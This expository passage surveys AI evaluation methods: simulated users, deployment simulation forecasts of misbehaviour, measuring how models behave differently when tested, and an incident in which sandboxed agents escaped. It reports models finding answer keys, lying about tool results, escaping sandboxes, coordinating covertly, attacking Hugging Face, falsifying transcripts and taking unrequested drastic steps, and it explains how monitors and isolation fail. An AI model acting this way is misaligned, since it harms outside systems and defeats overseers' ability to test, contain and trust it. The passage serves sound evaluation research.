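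The researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person by prompting it to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages containing polite words such as "please" fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people, and showed no more emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

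All the human conversations were with the same agent, so they don't show whether tests with simulators correctly identify the better of two agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents first, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Deciding like a customer

People who play customers are also limited because researchers have told them what to want. Someone instructed to book a flight never decides against it. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) distinguishes *communicative fidelity*, how closely a simulator talks like a customer, from *decision fidelity*, how closely it decides like one. To measure decision fidelity, Chen used records of 2,790 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI agent sells to parents acting for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended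 with the parent paying.

Chen stopped each sampled conversation at three points and had a simulator write the customer's next message, given the conversation so far and the customer's profile, which included details such as occupation and the child's age. Another language model then scored the real and simulated messages from 0 to 4 (resisting, exploring, engaging, considering, deciding). The difference between the two scores measures how much more eager the simulated customer is than the real one.

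In 374 conversations where Anthropic's Claude simulated the customers, the simulated messages scored on average 0.40 higher than the real ones for customers who didn't buy, and 0.09 higher for those who did. Non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their real messages but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones, while the share at the "considering" stage rose from 21.9% to 40.1%. One real customer wrote "Busy" where the simulated one asked the price. For buyers, the share at the "considering" stage also rose, from 33.7% to 46.6%. The average of 0.09 doesn't reflect this difference, and Chen describes the simulator as reproducing buyers almost exactly.

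These errors could mislead a company that wants to know which sales tactics work. After a sales pitch, real customers were considering a purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2% of the time. After a neutral question, the two rates were almost the same. An agent trained on these simulated customers would probably learn to pitch too much.

Chen also tried a prompt that told the simulator it could be uninterested, brief or impatient. The simulator's average error went from +0.24 to −0.04, but simulated non-buyers were still 0.10 too eager, and simulated buyers were now 0.19 too reluctant. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which users should be uninterested, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

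That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator could show the same pattern. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. The one who will buy asks the price (3 on the scale), and the one who won't writes "busy" (0). A simulator that produces each message half the time matches the overall mix of messages perfectly. But its average score is 1.5, which is 1.5 too high for the non-buyer and 1.5 too low for the buyer. Customers know things about themselves that they haven't written, so a simulator that has only the conversation can't match each message to the right person. Chen's evidence against the first simulator is stronger, because that one got the overall mix of messages wrong.

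For most tests, the right share of simulated customers must lose interest, and those customers must respond to the agent as real ones would. Each simulated customer doesn't have to match a particular real one. Testers could give each simulated customer a hidden level of interest at the start, in realistic proportions. Chen suggests something similar, a separate model of willingness that controls how cooperative the simulator is.

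Despite its title, the paper didn't test whether simulated customers leave a conversation, because at every point that Chen compared, the real customer had written another message. In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam recommends that testers compare simulators with records that include unanswered messages, dropped calls and abandoned chats. Tallam also proposes checking, for several pairs of agent versions, whether the version that does better in simulation also does better in real conversations. A simulator that passes only this check could still help a company choose between versions, but not estimate how often the chosen version succeeds.

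### Replaying conversations with a new model

Chen replaced the customer's next message. Developers can use the same kind of cut to replace the assistant's next message and estimate how a new model will behave before they release it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI, and call the method *deployment simulation* in their paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

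The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the current model, after removing identifying information. They pick user messages at random and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply in a setting that resembles the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, finalize the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs to forecast its frequency after release. Once the model is released, they grade real conversations the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

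This avoids the earlier problem with stored conversations, in which a customer says "that worked" to an assistant that never suggested anything. The old model's replies stay in the conversation, so the user's last message makes sense. The candidate writes one reply, and the test stops before anyone has to answer it.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned and claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

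They compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first was based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These exist for nine of the categories. The second was that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

Developers may mainly want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Over three releases, 13 rates in the nine shared categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six changes that the challenging prompts missed were in extremism, where neither model had failed on any of the prompts, so the prompts gave no direction. Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least that size.

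Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
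| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecast that lying about tools would triple was nearly exact. The forecast for *calculator hacking*, which means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low.

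Before looking at the real rates, Williams and colleagues had committed to a way of scoring the forecasts. If K of N real replies show a misbehaviour and the forecast rate is p, the score is

L = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

On this measure, where lower is better, deployment simulation did better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Errors on common misbehaviours raised the score the most. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and this raised the average more than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was off by a much larger factor. Without the fabricated facts category, deployment simulation would have had the better average.

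The method beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues consider the large changes the important ones. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because their rates changed. A developer who needs a forecast for every category has no evidence yet that this method is better than using the previous model's rates.

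The comparison with challenging prompts went better, with lower scores in six of nine categories, but this test has problems too. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved their software and replaced the forecasts after the release but before looking at the real rates. After looking, they found and corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts seem worse. They also found a copying error in the previous rate for fabricated facts that had favoured their own method. The final results are therefore less independent of the outcome than the registration suggests, but they are easier to trust because the team reported both errors.

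### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from their conversations with the old one. Williams and colleagues separate these by replaying GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations. Let r(5.4) be the real rate of some misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast. Let r(5.4→5.4) be the rate when it answers conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 itself. Then

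r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the *environment error*. Its numerator and denominator use the same model and conversations, so apart from chance, any difference between them must come from the simulated product, for example from a tool that works differently. The second factor is the error from old conversations. Its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulated product, and only the source of the conversations changes.

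The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate of a misbehaviour is 40 per 100,000, the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the forecast from the old conversations is 20. The simulated product makes the rate four times too low and the old conversations make it twice too high, so the forecast is half the real rate. A developer who looked only at the forecast would underestimate how unrealistic the simulated product was.

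Williams and colleagues expected old conversations to matter more than they did. The largest errors came mostly from the environment, and without its contribution the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected. They may be right, but later forecasts will have to test this.

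Old conversations also contain the old model's replies, so a mistake that the new model would make early on can't affect what follows. The driving tests on recorded frames had a similar problem, because the human driver had already corrected every error, and there the difference was large. Here, the error from using old conversations includes this effect, because GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its own earlier replies. If that error is at most a factor of about 2.5, the effect on any single reply can't be very large, unless other differences between the conversations offset it.

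Testers can measure r(5.4→5.4) only after release, but they can measure the environment error for the current model at any time by replaying it on its own traffic. This seems worth doing before every forecast. If the current model hacks the calculator far less in the replay than in reality, the forecast for the next model is probably too low as well.

Correcting the forecast by the same factor can make it worse, because an environment that misrepresents one model doesn't necessarily misrepresent the next by the same amount. The simulated rate for hate was 14.3 with GPT-5.2 and 25.1 with GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two gives about 31, which is closer to the real rate of 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1. But for sexual content, the same correction gives 81, which is further from the real rate of 110.2 than the original forecast of 92.1.

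The age of the conversations also matters. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week with a single model than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions during that time may explain some of this. The conversations with GPT-5.2 came from mid-December to the end of January, which includes the Christmas holidays, while the real rates for GPT-5.4 came from two weeks in March. Williams and colleagues now think using only the most recent conversations would be better. OpenAI used recent GPT-5.4 conversations for the forecasts it made before releasing GPT-5.5.

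### Whether the replies look like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so testers want simulated conversations to look like real ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional tests, including coding benchmarks and mathematics exams. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

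The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of traditional alignment tests. It wrote about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and 62–76% of alignment tests. The rates in simulated conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

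This was the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that already contained its own replies. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that they aren't in its own style. Testers could check this by repeating the measurements with a newer model on the same conversations.

### Simulated tools

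Most chats need few tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. It reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, and the results depend on the state of the systems it uses. Testers can't fully restore that state. If they connect an unreleased model to the live systems, it might delete or leak data, which is the kind of harm they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues have another language model write what each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, limited to tasks for which they had the complete state of the code. The agent in the original tasks was GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each task with simulated tools.

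The model that simulates the tools has the record of the original task, so it can return the same result if the new agent makes the same call. This also reproduces temporary faults such as a lost connection, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The model can also run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time of the original task, look up how tools responded in other tasks, and read from network services without changing anything.

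To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because two sets of endings can differ in how often the agent misbehaves without this judge detecting it. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, and the judge couldn't tell those apart either, yet GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories in OpenAI's simulations. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks with simulated tools. OpenAI reports that the misbehaviour rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

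The record of the original task helps less when the new agent takes a different approach. If GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in one file and GPT-5.5 starts rewriting another, the record has no results for most of GPT-5.5's tool calls. The copy of the code can still supply many of those results, but the simulating model has to guess how a live service would react to a change. New models are most likely to take a different approach when they can do things their predecessors couldn't.

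### Forecasts from public conversations

Few people outside OpenAI can use its private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had each of three GPT-5 models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these chats.

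The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is some help to an outside auditor, but hardly enough to determine which model is safer. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the forecasts were worst where current use has moved furthest from WildChat, especially for technical misbehaviour and for agents. Newer public data might improve them.

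An outside auditor usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which the graders use to detect misbehaviour such as lying. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. All of these comparisons concern OpenAI's models and ChatGPT users. WildChat also came from people using ChatGPT's models, so WildChat may be a poorer guide to other companies' products.

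### What deployment simulation leaves out

The ChatGPT conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from other companies' software. People may well use temporary chats for the subjects they are most anxious about, so excluding these chats could distort the rates for self-harm or mental health. The excluded traffic is an untested share ε of use, as in the earlier bounds. Williams and colleagues don't say how large it is, and they describe their rates as most representative of the traffic they kept.

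The method also stops after one reply. It can show that a new model agrees too readily with a deluded user, but not what happens to that user over the next twenty messages. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. However, they were forecasting the rate of misbehaviour per reply, and a harm that builds up over a conversation might barely change that rate. To study such a harm before release, testers need either people or simulated users to write the user's side of the conversation, and simulated users have the faults that Zhou and colleagues and Chen describe.

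Old conversations can't include requests that people make only because the new model has new abilities. For example, if a new version can control a user's bank account, the old conversations will contain hardly any requests to move money. The releases in the study were fairly small steps within one series, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence about larger jumps in what a model can do.

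Graders make mistakes too, and comparing the forecast with real conversations may not reveal them, because the same grader, GPT-5, produces both rates. If GPT-5 misses half of all lies about tools in both cases, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

Finally, some harms are too rare to show up reliably in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed must be more common than that to be found. The researchers assume that their audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times, and calculate that with 700,000 conversations it would detect only those more common than about one in 35,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Importance sampling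 could help if testers know which conversations make such a failure more likely. Otherwise they have to look for it with prompts designed to cause it, which is the kind of test that deployment simulation was meant to supplement.

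## Systems that recognise the test or act outside it

Prompts designed to cause a rare failure tend to look like tests, and a capable model may notice. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The model inferred from the odd, very specific form of the questions that it was probably being evaluated. It then guessed which benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, point out that the model got around the benchmark with the same reasoning skills the benchmark was meant to measure.

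Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language-model agent may behave differently because it is being tested, and it may be able to affect things outside the test environment.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues compare how a model handles the same task in two kinds of context, one that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary use. The context includes the model's instructions, its tools and the format of the messages. For a property P, such as the rate at which the model deceives its user, the *Evaluation Differential* is

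ED = P<sub>T</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>

Here P<sub>T</sub> is the average value of the property in test-like contexts and P<sub>D</sub> is its average value in deployment-like ones. If the property is a harmful behaviour, a negative differential means the model behaves better in tests than in deployment. Graders have to apply the same standard in both contexts, or a difference between graders will look like a difference in the model.

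A model can meet the definition without recognising the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 points on its scale between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. If users phrase their prompts differently from the testers, the test result will be wrong even if the model doesn't recognise the test.

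An average over both contexts can't reveal the differential. Suppose two models have to follow a safety rule, and half the runs are test-like:

| | Follows the rule in tests | Follows it in use | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The averages are the same, but the differential is 100 points for model A and zero for model B. More runs would only make both averages more precise. Most evaluations contain no deployment-like contexts, so they estimate P<sub>T</sub> and give no information about P<sub>D</sub>.

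Vishwarupe and colleagues give a worked example with invented numbers, in which a model schemes (pursues hidden aims of its own) in 5% of test runs. The testers want to claim that it schemes in at most 10% of cases in deployment. If other evidence puts the differential (the test rate minus the deployment rate) at −20 points, the deployment rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim is false. Any differential below −5 points would make it false.

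Even if a system recognises the test or acts outside it, success still shows that it can do the task under the tested conditions, provided it succeeded by using the ability being tested. When Claude took BrowseComp answers from the answer key, it showed that it could find answer keys, but not that it could do the research.

If testers know that a model behaves better in tests, they can treat the measured rate of bad behaviour only as a lower bound on the real rate. They can't say how much higher the real rate is.

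Claims that a failure rate stays below a limit are the most likely to be undermined, because a model might suppress the behaviour that the limit concerns. Vishwarupe and colleagues would withdraw such a claim for deployment when there is evidence that tests suppress the behaviour by more than the available margin. The claim can still hold if the test makes the behaviour more likely than real use does, for example by giving the model a strong motive. Testers would then have to show that the motive's effect outweighs any suppression, which they can't assume because the strong motive may itself make the scenario look like a test.

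To estimate the differential, testers can replay the tasks in a deployment-like context and then remove suspected cues one at a time. In the worked example, 100 independent runs in each context would estimate the 20-point gap with a standard error of about 5 points. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that removing one cue at a time can miss interactions between cues. Making a convincing deployment-like version is harder. When a task exists only as a test, Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the claim as undetermined.

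Vishwarupe and colleagues also suggest dividing the differential by the standard deviation of the scores, so that auditors can compare different properties. This gives −0.58 in the worked example. The standardised figure can mislead when harms are rare. If a model deletes important files in 0.1% of test runs and 1% of real ones, the harm is ten times as frequent in real use, but the standardised differential is only −0.12, which most researchers would call negligible. They tell auditors to report the raw figure as well.

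### How well models recognise tests

A model may suspect a test because of the task or because of the environment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source testing program in which a second language model plays the user and generates the tools' replies. To make the scenarios more realistic, they copied the tools and working methods of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

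The team also summarised tasks from records of its own institute's real work with Claude Code and reran them in the simulated environment, so that only the environment differed. It then showed three Claude models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation. The models did about as well as chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

When the simulated session contained a sabotage scenario instead, the models could usually tell that it was simulated. They often explained that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions. Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may be unavoidable but needn't invalidate the test. If the same situation came up in deployment, the model would probably suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This is reasonable as long as the model can't check its suspicion.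 A model that could look up whether its supposed colleagues exist might behave differently in the test and in deployment.

The models sometimes mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures count any mention of a test, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning.

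Human reviewers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and their tests wouldn't detect that.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured recognition across a wider range of tasks. They gave 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They chose the questions that worked best for each model. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random test transcript looks more like a test to the model than a random real one does. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

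Part of the models' success could come from the mix of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, and most of the rest showed agents at work, while only 56% of the real transcripts were chats. But a rule that labelled every chat a test would score only 0.60. The models did much better here than in the matched comparison by Souly and colleagues, probably because most benchmark questions aren't ones people ask in ordinary use.

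Li and colleagues also found that scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. The model accounted for 11.25% of the variance, and every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Replacing up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. The effect could therefore influence deployment simulation, where an older model wrote most of the conversation, although the replayed conversations in OpenAI's check looked no more like tests than real ones did.

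Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell, if it answers honestly, which nobody has verified. It doesn't show whether the model notices a test when nobody asks. To study this, Anthropic trained one copy of Claude to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate.

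Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The autoencoders' descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. They indicated suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

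These descriptions can be wrong, and they sometimes include details that don't appear in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods. The contrast with real conversations is more convincing than either test figure alone, because a method that produced false signs of suspicion at random would have produced them in real conversations too. Anthropic still reports significant rates of evaluation awareness for a later model, Mythos 5, which doesn't always put that awareness into words.

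### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make the simulated sessions harder to recognise. In *critique refinement*, the model that runs the simulation drafts four versions of its next message or tool reply. In each of two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticises every version and the simulating model revises it. Another copy then picks the version that looks most like real use, and the conversation continues with that version. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this with 149 Petri scenarios on four models in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*.

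They then showed each model a simulated session and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It actually did so this often:

| Model under test | Ordinary simulation | With critique refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

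The method helped with every model, but all of them could still recognise most of the tests. Some of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, since the researchers compared dramatic scenarios with ordinary chats. To remove that difference, they started simulations with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each result with the original session. Even with the best single technique, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still chose the simulation less than 20% of the time.

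This is a much worse result for testing than Souly and colleagues found with older Claude models, which were close to guessing. Newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, but the studies also used different sessions and questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether they are.

In coding scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the model inside the real software that connects it to its tools, such as Claude Code, and simulated only the tools' responses. With Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of simulated sessions chosen as more realistic from 9% to 21%. Combining this setup with critique refinement did better than either technique alone for every model they tried.

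Testers could use the resources that critique refinement requires to extend each test from 30 turns to as many as 235, with many fresh starts. When Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this, the longer tests produced more concerning behaviour, but even the most realistic attempts were less realistic than those from critique refinement. The refined tests also drifted from their purpose, particularly with GPT-5.5, whose advice seldom took that purpose into account. Letting a model advise on its own test also gives it a chance to influence the result, although Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model had tried to.

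In more realistic tests, concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 had taken drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found clear evidence of wrongdoing and had nobody to report it to. In the realistic versions, it usually had someone to contact, and it raised the matter inside the company. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests in the ordinary tests but sometimes went along with harmful requests in the realistic tests when the harm was hidden in routine work.

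These changes show that a crude test can make a model look either better or worse than it is, so testers can't assume that the Evaluation Differential is always negative for bad behaviour. They don't measure the effect of recognition, because the scenarios had changed too. A model may comply with a subtle request because it no longer suspects a test, or because the request is subtle.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

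A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. To find out whether awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep everything else the same. In an experiment that Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, came close to this. They trained a model not to scheme, and its covert behaviour in tests fell, but the training also made it more aware of its situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning.

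At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the model's awareness of being tested. The experiment still doesn't measure the rate in deployment, because a test can differ from real use in many other ways even when the model doesn't think about being tested.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of inhibiting the internal activity associated with a model's evaluation awareness. Some bad behaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while other evaluations showed little effect. Anthropic offered two explanations. Its tests may understate how readily the model would help with misuse. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also be suspicious of a real criminal. Thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right.

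Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much recognition could hide. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it does in use. If it recognises a share *a* of the test runs, then

P<sub>D</sub> = P<sub>T</sub> / (1 − a)

The real rate of misbehaviour is 1.35 times the measured rate when the recognition rate is 26%, and 20 times when it is 95%. Recognition also weakens the evidence from clean runs. If the model recognises 16% of 300 clean runs, only 252 count as evidence, and by the 3/*n* rule the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

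The models that Souly and colleagues tested were most suspicious of the sensitive, high-stakes scenarios, which are also the ones designed to elicit misbehaviour. The problem would be minor if models recognised tests at random. But if a model would misbehave in only 16% of the scenarios and recognised exactly those as tests, the other 84% would reveal no misbehaviour, however many times testers ran them. Testers therefore need the recognition rate for each kind of scenario as well as the overall rate.

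### Agents that reached real systems

A system can also go beyond the limits that testers set. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents had fewer safeguards than customers' versions and ran in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got onto the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research network.

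OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before use, and assumed that the agents were isolated from the outside and from each other. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. This service had its own internet connection and security flaws that nobody knew about. The agents used it to leave messages for one another and to reach outside systems.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents involved were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started. Some agents that found the board recognised that the others were doing something wrong and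 refused to take part.

Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most agents could already produce the expected answer by cheating, but they had read about the benchmark online and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

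The agents therefore recognised the test and acted on a mistaken theory of how it worked. Their behaviour also made the test less reliable as a measurement. Agents that share discoveries don't provide the independent trials that most estimates of a failure rate need. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, and testers normally rely on transcripts as a record of what happened.

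The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They lacked some of the agents' messages, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

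The first message had appeared in May, about two months before the attack. One team at OpenAI noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access late that month, but the people who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed, and agents soon had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

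### An environment that grows with the system

What belongs to the operating environment depends on what the system can do. For a weak agent, the package service was part of the equipment, and the description of the test could have safely omitted the service's flaws. A more capable agent could use the service to reach other agents, the internet and Hugging Face. A sandbox that is suitable for one model may therefore be unsuitable for a better one, even if nobody has altered it.

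The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI ran thousands at once, which unintentionally made each agent part of the others' environment. In a trial with one agent at a time, the agent would have had no others to exchange messages with, and the sandbox would probably have looked safer than it was.

A system's environment also includes whatever it can read. Claude found an answer key online, and OpenAI's agents read a paper about the benchmark they were attempting. Publishing a benchmark's details helps other researchers check it, but testers should assume that a system with internet access can find those details too.

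This makes it harder to decide in advance which part of the environment is relevant. Testers have to work out again what an agent can perceive and reach each time the model changes, and they can't do that just by reading the list of tools they meant to give it.

### What isolation has to show

Testers can respond by restoring the boundary around the test environment, since they don't need to represent the internet in the test if the agent can't reach it. OpenAI now plans more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. It also wants its networks built so that breaking into one service isn't enough to get outside. This resembles assume-guarantee reasoning, because the test results depend on the assumption that the sandbox contains the agent.

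Testers must then show that the boundary holds for every agent they run. Suppose each agent has a chance *p* of finding a way out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000, that chance is about 10% for a thousand agents and about 63% for ten thousand. If an agent that finds a way out can tell the others, they can all use it.

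A few hundred attempts without an escape are therefore weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 3 million attempts without an escape to show that *p* is below one in a million, and they would have to repeat the tests for a more capable model. They also need an argument from the sandbox's design that it will contain the model.

Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts would both fail once in 10,000 only if their failures were independent. In July, a single service was both the meeting place and the way out. OpenAI now plans regular automated attacks on its own defences, which should help to find such shared weaknesses but will miss any that the attacking models cannot detect.

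Monitoring can reduce how much depends on the barriers. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, if it had been running on these tests. But OpenAI improved that system after the incident, using the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so the system may be less good at catching other kinds. Monitoring also depends on agents writing reasoning that a monitor can understand, and Anthropic describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models.

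When responders at OpenAI receive one of the most serious alerts, they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on how much an agent can do in that time.

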